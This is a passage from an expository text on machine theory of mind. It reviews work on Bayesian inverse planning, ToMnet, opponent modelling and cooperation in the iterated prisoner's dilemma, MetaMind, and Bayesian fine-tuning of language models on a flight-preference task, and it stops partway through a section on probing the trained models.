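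These language models date from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed. Ying and colleagues also fitted $\beta$ and the thresholds to the human ratings, but the best GPT-4o prompt also included human ratings of four other sentences about the same maze. A larger limitation is that they designed the player's moves themselves, so the player had no real beliefs to compare the ratings with. The 0.76 measures agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about real people.

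### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Anna has hidden a present from Ben. To predict what she will do when he walks in, an observer needs to know where she thinks Ben believes the present is. If Ben suspects that she is trying to mislead him, the observer also needs to know what she thinks he believes about her.

The usual mathematical framework for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the full state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them as it acts and observes. In an interactive POMDP, the state also includes models of the other agents (Fei and Zhao, 2026, *Mental World Modeling*). Those agents may in turn model the first one, so a developer has to cut off the recursion at some level. At the lowest level, an agent treats the others as part of the environment.

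The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with each level. LaBToM works only at the first level and keeps its list of beliefs finite by dividing the probability in each belief into three equal parts and assigning each part to a possible state of the world. With three possible states, there are ten such beliefs, including certainty about one state and an even split over all three. Combining these with four goals and three true states gives 120 hypotheses, and processing each observed action takes about 0.1 seconds. With nine possible states, there are 5,940 hypotheses, and each action can take 20 seconds.

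The same scheme can be applied to beliefs about beliefs. Anna's belief then covers every combination of a state and a belief that Ben might hold, which is 3 × 10 = 30 combinations. Dividing three parts among 30 combinations can be done in 4,960 ways:

| Level | What the belief is about | Possible beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the present is | 10 |
| 2 | Where it is, and what someone else believes at level 1 | 4,960 |
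| 3 | Where it is, and what someone else believes at level 2 | About 550 billion |

The observer must also work out what a person would do under each of these beliefs, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) proposes several limits on the recursion. An observer goes no deeper than its own capacity or the capacity it attributes to the other person, whichever is lower. It considers fewer possibilities at each level and stops when another level would not improve its explanation enough to justify the effort.

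Cutting the recursion short may lose little when the agents are people, because people can manage only a few levels themselves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) lists "level-k" reasoning among the prominent models of human choice in games. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

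### When people do not choose as the rule assumes

Inverse planning can be badly wrong if people do not choose in the way the observer assumes. Suppose people go to the box they believe in 60% of the time, but the observer assumes they do so 90% of the time. Of those who walk to B, 73% believe in A, but the observer estimates 31%. Of those who walk to A, 86% believe in A, but the observer estimates 97%. The observer is overconfident in both cases, even though its prior is right and it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

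Lowering $\beta$ helps if people depart from the rule at random, but not if they consistently depart from it in one direction. For example, Anna may turn down a 60% chance of $100 and take a certain $50. An observer that assumes she maximises her expected winnings will attribute her choice to a belief that the chance is below 50%, when she may know the odds and dislike risk.

Language models seem to make this kind of assumption when they predict people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five models thousands of choices between pairs of gambles and asked what a person would choose. They compared the predictions with a large set of real human choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94,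 while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48.

Reasoning had mixed effects on accuracy. It raised the correlation between predicted and actual choices for all four models tested with and without it, for example from 0.48 to 0.61 for GPT-4o. But it increased the squared error for three of them. In a check on 1,000 choices, the models that reasoned gave the same prediction every time, whereas people often split between the gambles. A model that always predicts the more popular gamble can be right about most people and still be badly calibrated about any one of them. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

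One possible cause is that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so the training text makes people look more logical than they are. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) suggests another for strategic games, which is that people depart from the textbook solution because their thinking is limited, while a language model may have read the solution and can reproduce it without those limits.

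### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people make the same mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 cases in which someone chose one set of objects over others, and asked what the person preferred. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. This agreement helps a system predict how an onlooker will interpret an action, but it doesn't help an assistant learn what Anna actually wants, because the assistant and the onlooker may be wrong in the same way.

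Another reply is to keep Bayes' rule and learn the choice rule from data. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which simple machine-learning models captured people's choices between gambles, and a later study that got similar results by fine-tuning a language model. Some developers go further and learn the whole model of an agent from its behaviour, without specifying a choice rule. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* takes an approach between these two, using an automated search to find a readable formula that fits the choices.

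A third approach models the limits directly. In models of bounded rationality, people balance the quality of a decision against the time, information and mental effort it requires. Under such a model, Anna may look in the nearer box first because it takes less effort, not necessarily because she believes her keys are there.

The observer can also treat Anna's rationality as unknown. Suppose it gives equal probability to the 90% rule and the 60% rule. After Anna walks to B, the probability that she believes A falls from 0.8 to 0.57, between the 0.31 and 0.73 that the rules give separately. The observer also becomes less confident that she acts consistently on her beliefs, as the probability of the 60% rule rises from 0.50 to 0.63. With more observations, it could learn which rule fits her, if either does.

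The results on language models are also becoming dated, since the newest model Liu and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences become more human-like, while the most advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally. These findings concern how models choose, which may differ from how they expect people to choose, but they suggest that models' assumption that people are rational may not weaken in every area as models improve.

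### Writing the mental state out

A language model can predict what Anna will do next without stating what she believes. Several projects from 2026 require the model to write such beliefs down. Fei and Zhao define a world model whose state has a physical part, such as where the keys are, and a mental part, such as what each person believes, wants and feels. Actions also have a physical and a mental part. If Alice says "don't worry" while covering a folder with a newspaper, the physical part is the movement and the sound, and the mental part is the attempt to reassure Bob. Only the physical part determines whether the folder is covered, but both parts affect what Bob believes afterwards.

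Their system, MENTIS, uses existing language models without further training. It writes out the current state, works out what the person in question can see and know, predicts the physical and mental results of each possible action, and scores those results. Fei and Zhao tested it on 448 short scenes told in text, images or video. The task was to pick the person's most likely next action from six options. The scores below, averaged over eight models, are roughly the percentage of right choices:

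| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| See only the options | 31.3 |
| Answer directly | 63.3 |
| Reason before answering | 74.6 |
| Reason six times and take a vote | 77.9 |
| Write free-form notes on the state first | 80.3 |
| Fill in a structured physical and mental state first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental part of the state lowered the full system's score to 75.8, and removing the physical part lowered it to 71.4. On scenes between people, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26 points higher with MENTIS than when it answered directly, and on scenes about objects it scored 14 points higher. When Fei and Zhao replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with correct answers, correcting the predicted results of actions raised the score most, by 3.5 points. Describing the present state was a smaller source of error.

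Ordinary reasoning accounts for nearly half of the total gain over direct answers. MENTIS also simulates all six actions, so some of its ten-point lead over voting may come from extra computation. Its scoring penalizes socially inappropriate actions and rules out unsafe or illegal ones, so a system built this way would tend not to predict them, even though people sometimes do such things. The assumption of rationality has a similar weakness. MENTIS's model of a mind is also not provisional in the sense used here, because it records one version of the state without a probability for each alternative. The test measures only whether its final choice is right.

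In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang (2026) reports larger gains from a system that updates an explicit mental state as a person's history unfolds. The gains include 28.7 percentage points in predicting mental states and behaviour, and 39.3 points in predictions over long sequences.

Gurney and Marsella focus on where beliefs come from. Their example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, should believe that it contains chocolate. But if a trusted friend has already told her that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she should believe the friend. To infer Sam's belief, an observer has to reconstruct what information she received, in what order and from whom, and how much she trusted each source. Gurney and Marsella represent this as a graph linking people, facts and beliefs. If Sam has never encountered a fact, the graph has no link between her and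 that fact, which distinguishes ignorance from a false belief.

Gurney and Marsella argue that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes beliefs as given. That is only partly true of LaBToM, which infers the player's starting beliefs and updates them when the player looks in a box. But LaBToM doesn't model what people learn from each other or how much they trust the source, and the graph could add this.

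The theory gives up a full posterior in exchange for simplicity. An observer generates possible explanations one at a time and scores how well each fits the behaviour, from 0 to 1. In the version Gurney and Marsella implemented, confidence after trying several explanations with fits $f_1, f_2, \dots$ is:

$$C = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots$$

Suppose two incompatible explanations of Anna's walk each have a fit of 0.6. The confidence $C$ is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, although neither explanation is better supported. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that $C$ measures confidence that the behaviour can be explained, not that the chosen explanation is correct. An agent that treated $C$ as the probability of a particular belief would be overconfident. If confidence stays too low, the observer rejects its explanation and in future gives less weight to the relationships it relied on, such as Sam's trust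 in her friend. A working program shows that the theory's definitions fit together, but the theory has not yet been tested against human judgments.

### Programs written for the occasion

All these methods need someone to decide what goes into the model. In LaBToM, researchers wrote the rules of the maze and the possible goals by hand, which nobody could do for everyday life. Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that a language model should write a small model for each situation as it arises. Each small model is a probabilistic program, code that describes how uncertain causes produce what people observe. The language model supplies the relevant variables and background knowledge, and standard inference software then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of those causes.

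Tenenbaum and colleagues have tested a prototype on sports such as canoe racing and tug-of-war. From the match results, it estimates how strong each athlete is and how hard each one tried, as people do when they watch a match. The researchers then asked a second group of people to invent new facts, such as an athlete having a stomach virus or having just had an energy drink. The prototype added a variable for each new fact and worked out its effect. Its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning on its own. This partly solves the problem of the missing hypothesis, because the system can add a possibility that somebody mentions, but it still has to generate any that nobody mentions.

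Tenenbaum calls these results preliminary. Part of his case is that language models remain uneven, and his most recent example is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Fei and Zhao's results suggest that explicit structure is still useful but matters less as models improve. MENTIS beat six-way voting by 11.7 points with GPT-4.1 and by 7.1 with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. However, MENTIS does not use probabilistic programs, so these figures are better evidence for writing the state down than for leaving the updating to separate software.

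The language model's assumptions about people also carry over into any program it writes. In the canoe-racing example, the assumption was that stronger athletes probably put in more effort. If that is wrong, the inference software will update correctly from a false premise, as an observer does with the wrong value of $\beta$. But the premise is a line of code, which a developer can read, test against real races and change.

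## Learning to recognise agents from experience with many of them

In the methods above, a researcher or a language model writes down how agents choose before the observer has seen any. A network can instead learn the regularities in how agents choose by training on the behaviour of many agents. This is the same meta-learning loop as before, with agents in place of coins and actions in place of tosses. After training, the network's weights act as a prior over agents, and its summary of one agent's behaviour acts as the posterior.

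### The Machine Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an influential early version at DeepMind, called ToMnet. It has three parts, which train together:

- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The result summarises what the agent is generally like, such as which object it prefers.
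- The mental state net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the present state. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the places it will visit.

The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. At each step they could go up, down, left or right, or stay put.

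The simplest agents ignored the grid and chose each move with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had one favourite move. In another, most agents were erratic. Bayes' rule gives exact forecasts here. If an agent has made a move $n$ times out of $N$, the ideal forecast that it will make the move again is:

$$\frac{n+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the population, and is 0.01 for the habitual agents and 3 for the erratic ones. These are the ideal forecasts that an agent's next move will be left:

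| Moves seen so far | Trained on habitual agents | Trained on erratic agents | Trained on both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Left | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Left, left | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Left, up | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The learner in the last column infers both what kind of agent it faces and what that agent prefers. A repeated move suggests that the agent is habitual, and a change of direction almost rules that out.

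ToMnet's forecasts came close to the exact Bayesian ones. They were worse when an agent came from a population the network had not trained on, and the table shows how large the error can be. After seeing an agent move left once, an observer used to habitual agents gives a second left move a probability of 0.96, but the correct probability for erratic agents is 0.25.

In another group of agents, most planned efficient routes to a favourite object, but a fifth were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually took the nearest object. ToMnet could tell the two kinds apart after observing a single episode. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, the network predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, the network mostly predicted that it would take something nearby next time. In a related test, ToMnet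 did about as well as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards using a hand-written choice rule. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect ToMnet to need more training data than the Bayesian method when agents follow such a rule, but to work better when they don't.

The hardest agents to predict were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 new ones of the same kinds. They also gave it summaries taken from the wrong agent. The table shows the average log loss for the next action, where lower is better. Giving each of the five actions equal probability would score 1.61, assuming natural logarithms.

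| Summaries available | Right agent | Wrong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | – |
| Character only | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Both | 0.73 | 2.02 |

Both summaries helped, but using a summary of the wrong agent was worse than using none, and even worse than guessing. LeMémoire had the same problem when it used a memory from another world. An assistant that mistakes one user for another could also do worse than one that treats every user as new.

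ToMnet also sorted the agents that had sight but no memory into two groups that its designers had not noticed. The groups followed walls in opposite directions.

### A false-belief test on a grid

Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes swapped the objects' positions when an agent reached a particular square, in order to create false beliefs. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 area around itself, while ToMnet's input covered the whole grid. If the swap happened out of view, the agent headed back to where its favourite object had been, just as Sally looks for her marble where she left it.

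ToMnet predicted that a visible swap would change the agent's next move much more than a hidden one. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what the agent could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. A similar error in Anna's case would be to slightly change one's estimate of her beliefs because of a sensor reading she cannot hear.

The network could have got part of this result without modelling beliefs. Nearby objects usually affect an agent's next move more than distant ones, so the network could have learned to discount distant changes. That would also explain why networks that had never seen a swap in training made similar predictions. But when agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each could see, and predicted that those with a wider view would react to more distant swaps, which is harder to explain this way.

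Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. It learned that agents with a narrower view report more false beliefs. This method needs many belief reports, which people rarely provide. The agents' reports also did not influence their actions, so an observer could predict the reports well without knowing what drove the behaviour.

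The experiments left out much of what makes people hard to understand. The observer could see everything, each agent acted alone, and no agent had a reason to deceive. In New Scientist (2018), the roboticist Alan Wagner objected that the grid was too simple to support a claim about theory of mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues themselves presented the experiments as simple illustrations. The experiments show that a network can learn to infer an agent's type and predict the effects of its limited view without anyone specifying how the agent chooses.

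### Variety among training opponents

ToMnet only observes other agents, but an agent that plays with or against others also has to act on its model of them. Researchers call this problem opponent modelling, even when the "opponents" are teammates. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models handle opponents they had not encountered before in three games: escaping from predators, gathering food and cooking with a partner. The opponent switched strategy every ten episodes, without warning.

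The researchers generated 30 training opponents that differed in strength and style. To vary the styles, they rewarded each opponent for behaving in a way that revealed which one it was. Training on this set generally gave better results against new opponents than training on 30 hand-written scripts or 30 opponents from ordinary self-play. Increasing the set from 6 opponents to 42 generally helped too.

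Several older methods of opponent modelling beat plain imitation during training but often did worse than imitation against new opponents. The imitation method copied good play without trying to identify the opponent, so it couldn't make identification errors. Jing and colleagues' method, a Transformer that reads the opponent's recent moves, beat imitation in both settings. But its training opponents never changed while it played them, and Jing and colleagues say it may struggle against opponents that keep learning.

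### How adapting to others can lead to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied what happens when both sides learn. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time, with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

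In any single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect score lower than two who cooperate. Independent learners often end up both defecting.

Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had. Against fixed strategies, always defecting earns an average of 1 point per round and always cooperating earns an average of 0. But cooperating earns more against some of them, so the agent had to work out what it was facing.

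Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, predictive policy improvement or PPI, trains a recurrent network to predict the whole game, including the opponent's moves, the rewards and the agent's own actions. The agent uses this network as a world model and imagines 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value $Q(a)$ of each action. It then chooses with probability:

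$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the network's prediction of what the agent itself would normally do. The network trains again on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats.

Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes to the training separately. In the first, they told the agent who its opponent was, by giving it either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agent played only against another learner. With either change, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

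It seems odd that knowing more about an opponent should prevent cooperation. The explanation Weis and colleagues give is that an agent without this knowledge has to adapt during the game, and an agent that adapts can be exploited. Suppose an exploiter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. The average payoffs per round are then:

| Partner's behaviour | Partner earns | Exploiter earns |
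|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Alternates | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call the exploiter's strategy extortion. A partner that looks for its best response will settle on cooperating every time, although it gets only a seventh of what the exploiter gets. The exploiter gets nothing from a partner that always defects.

Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each one within an episode. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and took the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each agent's play made cooperating more rewarding for the other than defecting, so both became more cooperative, first within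 episodes and then in their learned strategies.

This last step was less reliable with A2C. In five runs, the two extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to defection. Training with the full mixture of opponents did not have this problem. In the PPI version without fixed strategies, Weis and colleagues also replaced the games used for initial training with random moves, so the comparison changed more than the choice of opponents.

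Whether a trained agent cooperates depends on what it infers about the other player. When it recognised a fixed strategy that did not punish defection, it mostly defected. It cooperates with other learners because they respond to its behaviour, and it might well exploit a very forgiving person. The experiments covered one game with two possible moves, so they do not show that the same route to cooperation would work among language-model agents, though Weis and colleagues hope it will.

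How a network carries out this inference is also unclear. *Attention as Natural Gradient* (2026), a position paper, proposes that each attention layer in a Transformer updates a set of probabilities over typical opponents, which would make the process close to Bayes' rule. But Weis and colleagues used recurrent networks without attention layers, so the proposal cannot explain their results as it stands.

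#### Predictions that change the opponent

An agent's forecasts about another learner affect its own actions, which in turn affect what the other learner does. Weis and colleagues call a stable outcome of this loop a predictive equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its model using the games the current models produce. They prove that certain forms of predictive equilibrium exist under standard mathematical assumptions.

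A model can be perfectly calibrated at such a point and still be wrong about how other agents would respond to something new. Suppose two agents always defect, and each gives the other's defection a probability of 1. Every forecast comes true, but each agent might have cooperated if the other had cooperated for a few rounds. Neither will find out, because neither tries it. An agent needs to predict such responses when it considers changing its strategy, and calibration on the games actually played doesn't test those predictions.

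### Understanding others by analogy with oneself

An observer rarely gets to see another agent's goals and beliefs, but it does have access to its own. MetaMind uses this to get around ToMnet's need for belief reports. As Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, describe it, each agent has a world model that represents its goal and its belief about the situation as lists of numbers. The agent learns to read other minds in four steps:

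1. It acts in the world and records its actions, goals and beliefs.
2. It trains one network to recover its goal from its actions, and another to recover its belief from an action and the goal.
3. It feeds the recovered goal and belief back into its own decision-making to check that they lead to the action it actually took.
4. It applies the same networks to the actions of others.

The agent then combines its estimates for everyone it can see and uses the result to plan. The agents exchange no messages.

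Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a team of units must coordinate although each sees only part of the map. MetaMind had a higher average win rate than MARIE, the strongest competitor, on nine of 13 maps, even though MARIE pools information from all the agents during training and MetaMind does not. On one hard map, MetaMind won 80% of battles, compared with 72% for MARIE and 46% for a system whose agents send each other messages.

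In the test most relevant to modelling others, Wang and colleagues replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. Averaged over eight maps, the median win rate was 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE. MetaMind also fine-tuned its belief inference on short recordings of the new partner's actions, so analogy alone does not explain the result.

It is hard to tell how much of MetaMind's success comes from inferring teammates' goals and beliefs, because these comparisons are between whole systems. All teammates have the same goal on nine of the 12 maps for which Wang and colleagues list the goals. Inferring a teammate's goal is trivial on those maps, so any advantage there must come from inferring beliefs or from some other part of the design.

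### When the analogy fails

Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which an agent will identify another's goal correctly. For every goal on its list, the observer predicts what it would do itself if it had that goal, and it picks the goal whose predictions fit best. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest difference between the predictions for the true goal and those for any other goal. Let $\delta$ measure how differently the observer and the other agent behave when they share a goal. The observer picks the right goal if:

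$$\delta < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 10. If $\delta$ is 4, the true goal's predictions miss by at most 4, and those for any other goal miss by at least 10 − 4 = 6, so the true goal fits best. If $\delta$ is 6, the true goal's predictions may miss by 6 and a false goal's by only 4. The observer then picks the false goal, and the procedure does not flag the error.

People could easily fail to meet this condition. For example, Anna might take a longer route to box A to avoid a colleague. A robot that always takes the shortest route, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she is going somewhere else.

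The observer's list of possible goals must also include the true one. Wang and colleagues warn that the method may fail with adversaries or with a large or changing set of unknown goals. It also fails when the observer can't see what the others are doing. Even when the true goal is on the list, the observer needs more evidence to identify it if the list is longer. Versions of MetaMind trained on one map took an average of 5.3 steps to identify a goal, while a version trained on all 13 maps took 12.3.

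MetaMind's inference uses the other agent's actions but has no separate input for what that agent has seen or heard. In the popcorn example, MetaMind could not use what Sam's friend had told her and would need to observe Sam's actions first.

### Comparing the approaches

Inverse planning needs no training agents, but somebody has to supply the choice rule and the possible goals. Learned models replace that work with experience:

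| Method | Training experience | Evidence about a new agent | Test on unfamiliar agents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | 1,000 random agents per population, or 120 neural ones | Up to ten single moves, or about four episodes | New agents of known kinds, and random agents of other kinds | Action probabilities, close to exact for random agents |
| Jing and colleagues' Transformer | 30 varied opponents | Part of the previous episode and the current one so far | Three groups of new opponents | Not tested |
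| PPI | 200,000 initial games, then 20,000 in each of 30 phases | The rounds played so far | A selection of fixed strategies | Probabilities for the opponent's moves, not tested |
| MetaMind | 100,000 to 400,000 steps of play | About 5 to 12 steps | Teammates from other training runs | One best goal and belief, with no probabilities |

Jing and colleagues, Weis and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all showed good performance at a task, but none of them measured calibration. They reported win rates, points and rates of cooperation, and an agent can do well on all of these while being far too sure about whom it is facing. Wang and colleagues list calibrated posteriors as future work, partly so that an agent could notice when a goal is new to it.

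ToMnet has the best evidence about calibration, but only for the random agents, where an exact answer was available. For the neural agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues reported log loss but not calibration.

One version of ToMnet also gave a spread of possible characters for each agent instead of a single summary. A blind agent's behaviour could not reveal which object it preferred, so the network used its prior for that preference. A provisional model should include this kind of uncertainty. However, as with evidential heads, the width of the spread depends partly on a penalty whose weight the researchers chose.

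A developer could test any of these systems by leaving one kind of agent out of training, such as those with sight but no memory. When the system encounters these agents, its forecasts should become less confident until it has observed enough of their behaviour to predict them. If it makes confident forecasts as though they were a kind of agent from its training, it has the same fault as the two-coin learner.

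## Keeping a distribution over what a user wants

A travel assistant that books flights for a stranger has to infer the person's preferences from a few of their past choices. It can settle on its best guess or keep a probability for every set of preferences the person might have. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a booking task small enough that they could calculate these probabilities exactly and compare language models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

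### The flight task and its exact solution

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A simulated user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ = 625 sets of weights, and excluding the one where every weight is 0 leaves 624 possible users.

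The exact Bayesian assistant starts by giving all 624 possible users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then averages the remaining users' preference weights and recommends the flight with the highest total under that average.

A smaller version shows why it keeps the whole list. Suppose only price and duration matter and each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which gives eight users. The first choice is between flight A, with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, and flight B, with a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.4. The user picks A. Four of the eight users would do this:

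| Weight on price | Weight on duration | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The average weights are now −0.75 for price and 0.25 for duration, so the assistant expects someone who likes cheap flights and slightly prefers long ones. In the next round, it recommends a flight with a price of 0.3 and a duration of 0.7, but the user picks one with a price of 0.4 and a duration of 0.2. Only the user in the first row would choose that flight. The assistant corrects its estimate at once because it had still given that user a probability of 0.25.

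Qiu and colleagues tested the language models after each round on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best of eight untrained models | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
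| Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |

The human figures are only roughly comparable, because they cover 48 of the users and the flights in the rounds themselves.

Untrained Gemma did not improve with four more rounds, and neither 30 rounds nor a prompt to reason step by step helped. Its difficulty was partly in using preferences rather than inferring them. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the exact assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, its accuracy hardly changed. When they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and used ordinary code to pick the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose to 48%.

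### Why uncertain guesses teach better than right answers

The training data consisted of 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the same recommendations as the exact Bayesian assistant, which were wrong about 40% of the time.

Suppose a user's choices so far imply a 50% chance that they will pick flight 1, 30% for flight 2 and 20% for flight 3. In ten such conversations, the user picks flight 1 about five times, flight 2 about three times and flight 3 about twice, for reasons missing from the model's input. A Bayesian assistant that recommends the most likely flight picks flight 1 all ten times. Its recommendation depends only on information the model also has, so the model can learn the rule behind it from fewer examples than if it were trained on users' actual picks.

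With unlimited data, training on right answers should work too. By the earlier argument about log loss, the model would learn the 50%, 30% and 20% probabilities and could then recommend flight 1. But limited data may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

They did rule out two other explanations. One was that mistakes help by keeping the model from memorising its training data, but Gemma reached only 45% when they replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones. The other was that the exact assistant taught well only because its prior matched the simulated users. But its student still reached 71% when they gave the assistant a prior taken from Gemma's own assumptions, and 66% when they gave it the opposite of that prior.

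This training is flawed as a way to teach calibration. The model learns from the flight the exact assistant recommends, but not from the assistant's estimate of how likely the user is to choose it. A model that learned to predict the recommendations perfectly would give that flight a probability of 100%, although the user would choose it only 81% of the time after five rounds.

### Hotels, shopping and real people

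Qiu and colleagues then tested the trained models on two tasks the models had not seen in training, choosing hotels and shopping for real products from their descriptions. A shopper might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt. The shopping task has no exact Bayesian assistant because nobody can list every preference a shopper might have. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma directly on shopping.

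| Gemma's accuracy after round 5 | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers about flights | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses about flights | 66% | 73% |
| Best comparison | 81% (exact assistant) | 84% (trained on shopping) |

The shopping result matters most in practice because it suggests that a developer can train a model on tasks where the exact answer is available, then use it on tasks where it isn't.

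The researchers also recruited 500 people as users. Untrained models did well with them from the start, because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve as they saw more choices. The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved and ended up more accurate than the exact assistant. People often chose flights that did not fit their stated preferences, and the exact assistant rules out a set of preferences after one inconsistent choice, which amounts to assuming that $\beta$ in the choice rule is infinite. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for mistakes might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against the assumption that people choose without error than against Bayes' rule.

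All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and the ones Qiu and colleagues trained are small. Tests of newer models mostly use other tasks. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns of a conversation. Larger models accumulated evidence better, but their updates matched the Bayesian posterior only occasionally. Current frontier models are far stronger than any of these. One that can run code could probably list all 624 users and solve the flight task exactly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the simulation described earlier. The shopping task would still be hard, because the model would have to supply the list of preferences itself.

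### Does the trained model hold beliefs?

A model could imitate the exact assistant's recommendations without representing what the user wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the models from the flight experiment to see whether these models were doing this. The paper's main results are for Gemma.

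In the fifth round, the model trained on guesses agreed with the exact assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, and the model trained on right answers in 69%. The first model also tended to be unsure in the same cases as the exact assistant. The correlation between the entropy of its choice probabilities and that of the assistant's was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the second model. When the first model disagreed with the assistant, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over the third.

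Next, they trained probes to read the user's preferences from each network's internal activity. A score of 0 means a perfect match with the exact assistant's beliefs, and an uninformed guess scores between 0.62 and 0.77. The probes scored 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on right answers, and recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

But a probe can find information that the model does not use. To test use, Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the average internal activity in 500 cases where the user clearly had some preference, such as for short flights. They blended this pattern into the model's activity in other conversations and checked whether the recommendation changed when the exact assistant's would have, and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.50. They also swapped the patterns between models:

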